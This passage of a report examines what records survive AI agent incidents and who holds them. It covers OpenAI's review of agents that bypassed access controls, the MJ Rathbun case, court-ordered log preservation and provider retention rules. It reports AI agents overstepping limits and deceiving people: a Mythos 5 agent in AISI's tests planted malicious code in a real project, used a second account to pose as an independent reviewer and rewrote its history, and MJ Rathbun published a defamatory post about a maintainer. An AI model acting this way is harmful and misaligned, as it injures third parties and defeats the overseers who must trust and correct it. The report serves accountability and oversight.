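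Some of those outside services kept public records. One opens web pages on request and publishes a report on each, so it recorded what the agents had asked for and sometimes what came back. From one report, the investigators could work out an agent's whole program. The program took a spreadsheet of prescription data from a test version of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website, averaged 12 values in each row it wanted, and sent out the results in pieces. Such a report is nearly as good as a transcript for establishing what happened. In a message on the German wiki dated 21 June, an agent asked other agents for prescription data from the same institute, which suggests that the two sets of traces come from agents with the same task.

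Other traces show what an agent attempted but not whether it succeeded. An agent tried to get a US Department of Education database to return more rows than it should, and a web archive preserved the requests. Majid and colleagues did not verify that the attempts worked. The department's server logs would probably show how much data the database returned.

The investigators couldn't rule out access to sensitive data because some records no longer existed or were inaccessible to them. Agents had run some scans privately. One mailbox was set to expire after 48 hours, and a file-sharing service the agents used kept files only briefly. The investigation looked back over six months, so most such temporary records would have expired long before it began.

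| Evidence | Open to the public? | Who might still have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Public scan reports | Yes | Anyone who saved them |
| Private scans | No | The scanning service, and the operator if it kept transcripts |
| Messages in the expired mailbox | No | The sender, and the operator if an agent read them and it kept the transcript |
| Files on the short-term service | No | The operator, if an agent read or wrote them and it kept the transcript |
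| Instructions and reasoning | No | The operator, and perhaps the provider |

A private scan may still exist, and the scanning service could release it voluntarily or under a court order. A mailbox provider that has already deleted the messages can't produce them, even if ordered to. But the messages are permanently lost only if nobody else recorded them, and a complete transcript would include any email the agent had read. An outside investigator who finds an empty mailbox can't tell whether copies remain in a company's logs.

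Resets had erased a small part of the evidence for METR's inquiry at OpenAI. OpenAI still had the rest and decided how much of it METR could see, so the problem there was access. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher whom Nolan cites, compared the inquiry to a plane crash investigation with the wreckage already destroyed, but that comparison fits only the erased part.

Majid and colleagues also said they would need the full transcripts to judge the agents' intent. A request for a configuration file looks the same on a public website whether the agent was trying to break in, guessing at a likely source of data or following a tip from another agent.

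The warning about sensitive data soon looked justified. As far as the investigators knew, the agents had retrieved only public data from the test systems. But on 2 October, the day after the investigators published, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June, along with historical bushfire data that was not public.

### Cases with no known operator

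Nobody has publicly linked some of the other traces to any company. Transluce, a non-profit research group, publishes cases of agent activity on the public internet, some of them from volunteers. Its *Incident Investigations* includes a case from October 2026 in which agents searched five archives of historical newspapers through a public scanning service. In another case, agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, with the code for one analysis spread over 42 web addresses. Transluce lists both as "Model and operator unknown".

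In the second case, the agents were answering a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of AI models. Any developer, university or hobbyist could have given them that question, so even a perfect reconstruction of their work would not identify the operator.

In a third case, versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and get past checks meant to block automated visitors. Transluce did not establish that any of them succeeded. The models were running public benchmarks, and Transluce could name them, probably because somebody had published which model made each run.

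"Unknown" here means unknown to Transluce. Whoever ran the newspaper searches may still have a full transcript, or may have deleted everything the same day. Transluce can't ask an unidentified operator to keep its logs, so any that exist now may expire before anyone identifies the operator.

### Fifty petabytes of records

OpenAI holds records that could answer many of these questions about its own agents, but it has not finished reading them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page the company has kept updating since July, describes problems beyond ordinary security breaches, such as agents posting on other people's websites. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the review covers roughly 50 petabytes and that OpenAI expected it could take months. The count of more than 100 organisations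 covers only notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

The review costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). At that rate, three months would cost about $45 million. Few operators could afford a similar review, so an operator that plans to keep all its agents' records also needs a cheap way to search them.

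In the New South Wales case, OpenAI had evidence of the agents' access for about three months before noticing it. The agents accessed the site in June, and OpenAI discovered this on 29 September. The Guardian attributed the delay to the volume of data. OpenAI told the state government, which had not known about the access either, after a 48-hour review.

A website can also lose its own evidence during a delay like this. Suppose the New South Wales website kept its server logs for 90 days. Even the logs from 30 June would have expired on 28 September, the day before OpenAI found the access. The state would then have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agents had taken, without records of its own to check that account.

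OpenAI has published summaries of what it found, in categories such as using exposed credentials and bypassing access controls. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) notes that the summaries are anonymous. This protects the organisations concerned, but it also makes it hard for Transluce or Asymmetric Security to match a trace they have found with a case OpenAI has confirmed.

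Anthropic has had the same difficulty with unread records. It searched 481 million of its own transcripts in two stages and picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, for closer review. Even so, it did not find a January incident until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

### The UK AI Security Institute's own runs

AISI was investigating its own agents and had far less material to read. In July 2026 it was testing how well models could break into simulated computer networks. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 122 runs and 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

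| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

On these figures, 21% of the Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, against 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. A single agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and some later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not all independent.

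AISI could fill in such a table because it kept a transcript of each run and knew which model it had assigned to that run. Reviewers who found an action in a transcript therefore knew which model had taken it. A transcript typically includes the task instruction, the agent's comments and its tool calls, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

Public evidence would have been much less reliable. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026) summarises AISI's technical report, which describes an agent that exposed the access token for its account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Agents in other runs found the token and used the account. GitHub's records would therefore show the work of several agents under one account, the same problem that shared logins caused for OpenAI and Kubo.

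In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer about the code. A second account then appeared and said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong.

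On the public page, this looked like a disagreement among three people, but the agent's transcript showed that it controlled both accounts defending the code. An illustration from the technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), includes a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to delay the second comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent also rewrote the public history of its code changes after people challenged it. It could do this on its own GitHub pages, but AISI says no agent attacked AISI's systems, so the transcript should still show the original order of events.

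### Why detection took days

The first unsanctioned action took place on 25 July, and AISI noticed on the morning of 28 July. The delay arose because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these runs as they happened, although transcripts were accumulating the whole time. Its general security monitoring raised the alert after detecting data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The test team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped all the runs within an hour.

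According to Pignati, AISI says live monitoring is hard in this kind of test because permitted and forbidden actions both look like hacking. This only partly excuses the delay. The agents could have solved the task without using the open internet, so a simple alert whenever an agent created an account on an outside website would probably have caught the worst case much sooner.

AISI's staff then reviewed all 122 runs by hand, with help from automated scanning. The transcripts held more than 212,000 messages, about 1,700 per run. A small team could review that many, so AISI did not have to rely, as METR did, on a selection made by software or another company.

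The complete set also let AISI test whether a mistake in the prompt fully explained what the agents did. In several runs, the mistake had ruled out the intended way into the network, so the agent believed that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. AISI compared these runs with others that had correct instructions and found that some agents had behaved the same way in those too.

It is unclear from the transcripts whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and AISI says the evidence is mixed. Pignati goes further, arguing that the model recognised its targets as real several times and carried on regardless. In one passage that supports this, the model reasons that GitHub is probably genuine. But the runs were long, and the software compacted the context along the way. According to Pignati's own summary of the report, compaction could turn a suspicion that somebody might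 be real into a confident statement that the person was part of the simulation. An agent could therefore have correctly suspected that a target was real and later been working from a false summary, so investigators need saved copies of the compacted context here too.

Majid and colleagues were therefore right to ask for transcripts before judging intent, though AISI's experience suggests they might still have been unsure after reading them.

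AISI keeps its old transcripts, so it could also search them for earlier incidents it had missed. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Outsiders have less evidence. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left on the site, which was sensible because some of it was malicious, but others can no longer examine that material. AISI has said that METR will carry out an independent review, though the two were still working out its scope when AISI published its report in August.

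## The agent MJ Rathbun and the search for its operator

AISI could name the model behind every action because it had started the runs itself. By contrast, when an agent with a memory and its own blog attacked Scott Shambaugh by name in February 2026, he had no idea who ran it.

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project had received so much poor AI-written code that it required every contribution to involve a human who understood it. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, describes how an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement for a task labelled "Good first issue", which the maintainers had set aside as practice for new programmers. Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent, known as MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him.

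The 11 February post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice and attributed the rejection to his supposed insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog, Shambaugh says the agent searched his past contributions and personal information and presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The agent later apologised in another post but left the attack online.

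Secondhand accounts of the case soon contained errors too. Ars Technica ran a story with AI-generated, made-up quotations attributed to Shambaugh, and later withdrew it. The reference site Longterm Wiki has a cached copy of the apology, which begins "I crossed a line", but summarizes it as a post about Matplotlib's design. Anyone investigating such a case needs the original posts.

### What the agent kept and who held it

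MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer for days with little supervision. *SOUL.md*, a web page linked to OpenClaw's creator, explains that each session starts fresh and loads its context from files. One of these files, also called SOUL.md, sets the agent's personality. MJ Rathbun's copy included the line "Each session, you wake up fresh" and an instruction to read and update its files, because they were its memory. The agent's persistent memory was therefore stored only in files on its operator's machine.

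| Record | Who held it | What came out | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, comments and blog posts | GitHub, in public | Nearly everything | Yes |
| SOUL.md after the attack | The operator | The operator's copy and a less complete one from the agent | Only that the two copies mostly match |
| Earlier versions of SOUL.md | The operator, if they survived | Nothing | No |
| Other settings and memory files | The operator | A partial description by the agent | No |
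| The operator's messages to the agent | The operator, and perhaps the model providers | A few quotations | No |
| The model's inputs and reasoning | The operator and the providers, if they kept them | Nothing | No |

MJ Rathbun's memory was of almost no use to Shambaugh in holding the agent to account, because he couldn't read it and the person who could had good reason to stay hidden. Most of what Shambaugh learned in the first week came from GitHub, which would have kept the same records for an agent with no memory.

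### Who ran it

The agent's page, *About MJ Rathbun*, names no operator and describes the agent as a scientific programmer. Shambaugh appealed for the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. As proof, he asked them to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible test of who controls an account, but it is weaker for an agent's account than for a person's because a stranger might have been able to persuade the agent to post the key.

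Six days after the attack, someone claiming to be the operator published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. Its appearance there is good evidence that the writer controlled the blog. The writer apologized to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The AI Incident Database's entry, *MJ Rathbun*, lists the deployer as unknown. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic, but kept them to himself because he thought a witch hunt would do no good.

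GitHub could probably have narrowed the search, since platforms normally have an email address and recent network addresses for each account, and a court can order them to hand these over. Tracing the operator through the model providers would have been harder. The operator claimed to have switched between several of them so that no single company could see everything the agent did. If so, an investigator would have had to work out which companies to ask, and each would have had only part of the agent's history.

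### What it was told

According to the statement, the operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, write about its work on a blog, and set its own reminders for almost everything. The operator's messages were mostly a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The published SOUL.md called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to champion free speech and not let people or AI intimidate it. Shambaugh points out that the file contains none of the usual tricks for getting a model past its safeguards.

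No outsider can confirm that the agent had this version of the file on 11 February. The operator could have edited it before publishing it, and OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite its own personality. The agent also published a copy, without the last several lines, but both copies could have come from the same edited file.

The operator couldn't say when two important lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added to the file. The file also contained an instruction for the agent to tell the user about any change. So either a person wrote those lines, or the agent ignored that instruction, or the operator paid no attention to the notice. The free speech line misspells "amendment", a mistake more likely from a person than from a language model, which is slight evidence that the operator wrote it.

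Shambaugh was right to ask for the file's history, but the operator published only one version. Regular snapshots like Springdrift's would probably have shown when each line appeared, though not always who wrote it.

### Whether a person directed the attack

In the statement, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before the agent published it. Between these two denials, the operator writes, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out a "not", since the sentence otherwise contradicts the rest of the statement, but confirming this would require seeing the messages themselves.

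The best independent evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. Using Robert Lehmann's method, Shambaugh found that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern makes it unlikely that a person did all the work by hand, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because an order could be one line long and would not appear on GitHub.

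Shambaugh later put odds on three explanations:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without direction or approval | 75% |
| The operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it, and posed as an agent | 5% |

The last possibility has some precedent. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social site for AI agents.

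Several of Shambaugh's reasons for the 75% estimate are good reasons to think that software wrote the post. The research was too fast for a person, the text contained typical AI errors, and it used plain apostrophes where the operator's statement used curly ones. But this evidence doesn't show whether someone had asked for the post. On that question, Shambaugh relies more on the operator's word, the personality file the operator supplied, and the agent's later behavior, including its apology. The estimate is reasonable, but a log of the operator's messages could overturn it.

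Because this agent had memory, people could also read its own account. In a GitHub comment, it wrote that its operator's guidance had come only after the attack, which supports the operator. But in the same comment it named itself as its own deployer. The two accounts of the guidance also differed. The agent described instructions to work things out with maintainers and not to waste tokens arguing, while the operator claimed to have answered its reports of criticism only with "you should act more professional". Both could be right if there were several messages. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

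Shambaugh also argues that the exact explanation matters little because, whichever one is correct, personal attacks of this kind are now easy to carry out and hard to trace. That is true for the next victim, but the explanation matters more for deciding who is to blame. A person who orders a smear has done something worse than a person who supervises an agent badly, and if the agent rewrote its own personality, some of the responsibility lies with software that encourages such changes.

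### What an identifier would contain

After the attack, Shambaugh called for rules on identifying AI agents and tracing their owners, which platforms would have to enforce. Researchers had been working on such proposals for two years. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests giving each agent a unique identifier that links its actions to the agent and its user, developer and deployer. An attached "agent card" would hold further details.

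In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose attaching the identifier to an instance, such as one chat session with a model. They compare this to an aircraft's identifier, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 but can also lead to information about other 747s. They think identifiers are most justified where an AI system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting real people. MJ Rathbun contacted real people, and the invented payment agent makes payments.

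*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) sets out formally what counts as an identifier. Let v(i, x) be the value of attribute i for agent x. The attribute is an identifier only if every agent in the group has a value for it and

v(i, x₁) ≠ v(i, x₂)

for any two different agents x₁ and x₂. The version of the model fails this test, because thousands of agents can run the same version. The paper calls such attributes partial identifiers.

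Partial identifiers can still be useful together. Suppose 100,000 agents are running on people's computers. One in ten uses a certain model, one in 50 was active on GitHub in a certain hour, and one in 200 has a certain setting. If these attributes are independent of each other, the expected number of agents with all three is

100,000 × 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/200 = 1.

An investigator with that data might find a self-hosted agent that has no identifier. The same method could expose an operator who had done nothing wrong.

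Even a proper identifier can stop being unique. Shambaugh describes agents like MJ Rathbun as editable and endlessly copyable. If an operator copies an agent's whole folder, including its identifier, to a second machine, two agents will share that identifier, and they may behave quite differently after a week of separate experience.

### Who would issue it and how a victim would use it

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* favors decentralized identifiers, which software generates cryptographically so that they are unique without a central provider. The holder can prove control of one by signing a message with a private key. An operator could create one without giving anyone a name, and a signature leads to a person only if someone has recorded who holds the key. If the agent had used one, Shambaugh could have confirmed that two posts came from the same key, but he already knew that they came from the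 same account.

That someone could be the model provider, the platform where the agent acts, or a public registry. A provider would have been a poor choice for MJ Rathbun, whose operator switched between several. GitHub would have been better because it hosted the submission, the comments and the blog.

If GitHub had required an identifier for every agent and checked who operated it, Shambaugh could have quoted the identifier in a complaint on 11 February. GitHub could then have paused the agent, passed the complaint to the operator and told them to keep the personality file and all messages. It could have kept the operator's name private unless a court ordered otherwise.

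*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares this kind of targeted action to an operating system using process numbers to restrict one program without stopping the rest. The operator instead let the agent run for six more days, during which it could have edited its own files. Pausing the agent early and ordering those files preserved might have helped Shambaugh more than learning the operator's name.

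### Agents that last a few minutes

An identifier doesn't depend on the agent's memory, so it can work for a stateless agent. But the issuer's record has to outlast the agent. If a session ends after four minutes and the victim complains a month later, somebody must still be able to look up the identifier and find the operator, the model version, the start and end times, and the location of the log.

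One identifier per session would not be enough. If a reminder had started a new session of MJ Rathbun every half hour, the 59 hours would have included 118 sessions, and Shambaugh would have seen 118 apparently separate agents. It would be better to have one number for the operator's whole deployment and another for each session. The deployment number would lead to the person responsible, and the session number to the part of the log that shows how the agent came to write the post.

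The deployment number would also have to stay the same when the operator changes the model or the agent edits its personality. Otherwise an operator could get a new identity by switching providers. For the payment firm, the same two numbers would solve the problem of a dozen agents sharing one bank login, if the software sends them with every payment.

### Evasion, privacy and theft

The most obvious weakness of agent identifiers is that operators can refuse to use them. Shambaugh notes that OpenClaw agents run on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, some with open-source models, and that no central body can shut them down. Supporters of identifiers reply that the other party to a transaction can require one. A bank could refuse instructions from an agent without an identifier, wherever the agent runs.

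*Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts that this will be easier for services that deal only with agents than for those that also serve people. GitHub serves both, so an operator could pass an agent off as a person. The operator could also call it an ordinary program. Ordinary programs normally have no identifier, and according to the paper, the scheme probably couldn't be extended to all software.

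MJ Rathbun would have been fairly easy to catch, because its profile had a row of the crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw. A rule at GitHub would probably have worked against a careless operator like this one, but not against somebody who set out to smear a person and hide. The rule would still help somewhat if most honest operators complied, because platforms could then treat unidentified automated accounts with more suspicion. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described these schemes as early work and said it was too soon to tell whether they would be practical at scale.

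Identifiers also put operators' privacy at risk. Somebody might want to run a harmless agent without attaching their name to everything it does, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. This risk would be smaller if the issuer kept the name and showed the public only a number. Shambaugh was willing to deal with an anonymous operator, so this arrangement might well have satisfied him. But the issuer would then have a list of names that thieves could steal or a government could demand.

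Attackers could also steal the identifiers. An agent that can read its own signing key can leak it, as one of AISI's agents leaked its GitHub token. The software around the agent should therefore hold the key and sign on the agent's behalf. This protects the key from the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't stop an operator from lending the key to someone else.

### A name without a record

If a registry had given Shambaugh the operator's name an hour after the attack, he could have complained to that person or sued them, and the agent would probably have stopped sooner. He still wouldn't have known whether the operator had ordered the post. In the Hugging Face attack, too, the matching credentials led to OpenAI but didn't explain why its agents had acted.

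Issuers could give identifiers only to operators who agree to keep logs, and the agent card could list where the logs are and how long the operator keeps them. But the logs of a self-hosted agent are on the operator's own machine, so the operator can change them after a complaint.

Each time SOUL.md changed, the software could send the issuer a hash of the new version, and the issuer would record the time without seeing the text. In a dispute, the operator would produce the file, and anyone could check it against the hash in force on 11 February. The software could also send hashes of the operator's messages. An operator who controls the software could still send a false hash, but would have to plan the deception before anyone complained. If the hashes were honest, the operator could refuse to produce the file but could not pass off a milder version as the one the agent had read.

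## The court order to keep ChatGPT conversations

MJ Rathbun's operator could edit or delete every file on their own machine, but not the copies that the model providers may have kept. Providers delete most of those copies on a schedule. Court papers in a copyright case against OpenAI describe how the company deletes its copies and what happened when a judge interrupted the deletion. The case is about newspaper articles, but the order also covered the service that developers use to build agents on OpenAI's models.

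The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and several other news publishers brought similar suits. The publishers argue that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT repeats some of them. They wanted logs of real conversations to find out how often it does so.

### The order of 13 May 2025

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to keep its logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a blanket order at first, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had told it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would do so voluntarily, and the publishers had given her figures suggesting it was deleting many chats. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise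 be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with the API, through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI stored no inputs or outputs for those API customers, so it had nothing to preserve.

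The order could preserve only chats that OpenAI had not yet erased. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) date their request to 13 January 2025, 120 days before the order. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, so a chat that a user deleted on the day of the request could have been erased by 12 February. The order probably preserved chats that users had deleted since about mid-April, which would explain why OpenAI describes the preserved data as running from April to September.

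Three days after the order, Wang refused to reconsider it and explained why deleted chats might matter. She had earlier imagined a user who gets round the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If enough people did that, the surviving chats would contain fewer copied articles than the deleted ones. Suppose users delete one chat in ten, and copied articles appear in 1 per million of the surviving chats but 20 per million of the deleted ones. The true rate is

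0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per million.

A sample of any size from the surviving chats would show about 1 per million. The same bias can affect an inquiry into an agent if the agent's operator chooses which sessions to delete.

### OpenAI's objections and the end of the order

OpenAI (2025) took its objections to the district judge on 3 June. People use ChatGPT for household budgets, wedding vows and confidential business matters, and OpenAI had promised them control over what it keeps. It argued that the publishers had no evidence that anyone deletes chats to hide copying, and had not yet sampled the tens of billions of conversations it already kept. It also said full compliance would take months of engineering.

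The complaint about missing evidence is partly circular, because nobody can show what deleted chats contained. The objection about proportion is stronger, because the order overrode the choices of a huge number of people outside the dispute to catch a group that might have been tiny. District Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

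OpenAI stored the deleted chats separately and let only a small legal and security team open them. The order did not give the chats to the publishers. At a hearing in May, Wang stressed that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports.

With both sides' agreement, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve new data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts linked to about 90 websites, most of them news sites, judging by their names. This duty was much better targeted than the original because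 it did not affect other users' deletions.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read a sample of the chats OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a start.

OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) pointed out that people entrust ChatGPT with files, credentials, payment information and agents that act for them. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*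 reports that Stein sided with Wang on 5 January 2026 and rejected the search proposal and the privacy argument.

By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, but with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. In March she ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

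In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for losing evidence. They allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs and billions of consumer chats, and that it kept deleting chats after the May order. They say it had to replace more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't readily search its logs, although it already had 78 million de-identified conversations and tools to search them.

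The publishers also complain that OpenAI made tens of billions of chats unsearchable by compressing them. This complaint is weaker, because the compressed chats still exist and OpenAI planned to decompress some of them to draw the sample of 20 million. The loss of the API logs is worse, because nobody can recover them. OpenAI normally deletes API logs after 30 days, so the same loss would occur if nobody suspended that policy.

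OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). A court can penalise a party for losing evidence it had a duty to keep, but the publishers' account is still an allegation.

The sample now matters to the main case. In an October brief, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000, or about 12,000 in every ten billion chats at the same rate. The sample is large enough to estimate a rare event reasonably well, but only if the missing chats resembled the surviving ones. The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. The court had still not ruled on summary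 judgment on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### What providers keep now

Consumer services keep chats so that people can return to them. Developers usually keep their own records, so providers store less for them, mainly to check for misuse. *Your data*, OpenAI's guide for API customers, distinguishes abuse monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, from application state, which is the data a feature must store to work.

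| Type of access | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (2025 terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training (2025 terms) | 18 months by default; up to three years if a person has reviewed the chat; 72 hours for temporary chats |
| Ordinary developer access | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; some stored conversations until the customer deletes them | At least 30 days for the most capable models | 55 days for abuse monitoring |
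| Zero data retention | For approved customers, on eligible features | For eligible customers; for the most capable models, only by special arrangement | For eligible cloud customers, with exceptions such as a 30-day copy when the model uses Google Search |

OpenAI's zero data retention has exceptions. The API's agents and conversations features are ineligible and can store data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's terms. If an agent uses a tool on another company's server, that company's retention policy applies to the data it receives. For an ordinary API customer, OpenAI can keep abuse logs beyond 30 days if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or somebody else from harm.

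In 2026 Anthropic made retention stricter for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists them, from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June to Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 in November. By default, Anthropic keeps their inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless it needs them for a safety investigation or a legal duty. The rule also applies when the models run on other companies' cloud platforms. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the retained data stays with the cloud provider, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

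Anthropic introduced the rule because some misuse shows up only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works, and each would look like an isolated odd request. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. If the safety software flags something, a few approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

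Business customers objected to the rule, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes Anthropic backing away from it in September. The retreat was partial, because the 30-day default still applied to the models added in November. Anthropic temporarily offers zero retention to eligible companies that use the Fable models for internal work. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

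OpenAI still offers zero retention, including a version with automated safety monitoring and storage that the customer controls. But it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice. It may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that people don't review unless the law requires it. In cases of severe risk, it may instead keep content that its software flags and have people read it.

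If the customer controls the storage, the operator again holds the evidence. An outside investigator would need to know whether the customer can alter the data or delete it early.

### Reasoning that the customer holds but can't read

If a developer tells OpenAI's API not to store responses, the developer's software has to resend the full history with each call. Investigators can therefore find the whole session up to the last call in that call's log, unless the software has shortened the history. They can also use the provider's logs of earlier calls to check whether the developer changed a reply before sending it back.

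An agent's reasoning is harder to carry forward. Before it calls a tool, a model may write a long passage working out what to do, and it needs that passage again when the result comes back. Providers often don't want customers to see the raw text, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. So they can encrypt the reasoning before returning it. The customer's software sends it back with the next call, and the provider decrypts it for the model. Anthropic and Google use what they call signatures for a similar purpose.

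If r is the reasoning and k is the provider's secret key, the customer receives

b = E(k, r)

where E is the encryption method. To recover r, someone needs both b and k. Under zero data retention, the customer can save b but doesn't have k, while the provider has k but doesn't keep b. Neither of them can read the reasoning alone.

In the payment example, the firm could save the blocks from Tuesday and later ask the provider to decrypt them. In principle this would work if the provider still had the key and either agreed to use it or was ordered to by a court. The firm might also be able to rerun a step by sending the saved blocks back unread, as long as the provider still offered the model and accepted the old blocks. If the firm's software threw the blocks away, the raw reasoning would be gone, but the firm would still have the inputs, tool calls and outputs, and any readable summary of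 the reasoning the provider had supplied.

### A payment error found on day 45

Suppose the firm's agent sends the $4,200 to the wrong account on day 0 and the session ends. This time, instead of ringing on Friday, the supplier waits until the invoice is overdue and sends a reminder on day 45. By then, the provider has already deleted its copy of the session, on day 30.

The bank still has the amount and the receiving account. Whether anyone can reconstruct what the model read and wrote depends on the arrangement:

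| Arrangement | Who has the record on day 1 | Who has it on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat that the user keeps | User and provider | User and provider |
| Consumer chat that the user deletes on day 0 | Provider | Normally nobody |
| Ordinary developer access, operator keeps a log | Operator and provider | Operator |
| Ordinary developer access, no operator log | Provider | Normally nobody |
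| Zero data retention, operator keeps a log | Operator | Operator |
| Zero data retention, no operator log | Nobody | Nobody |

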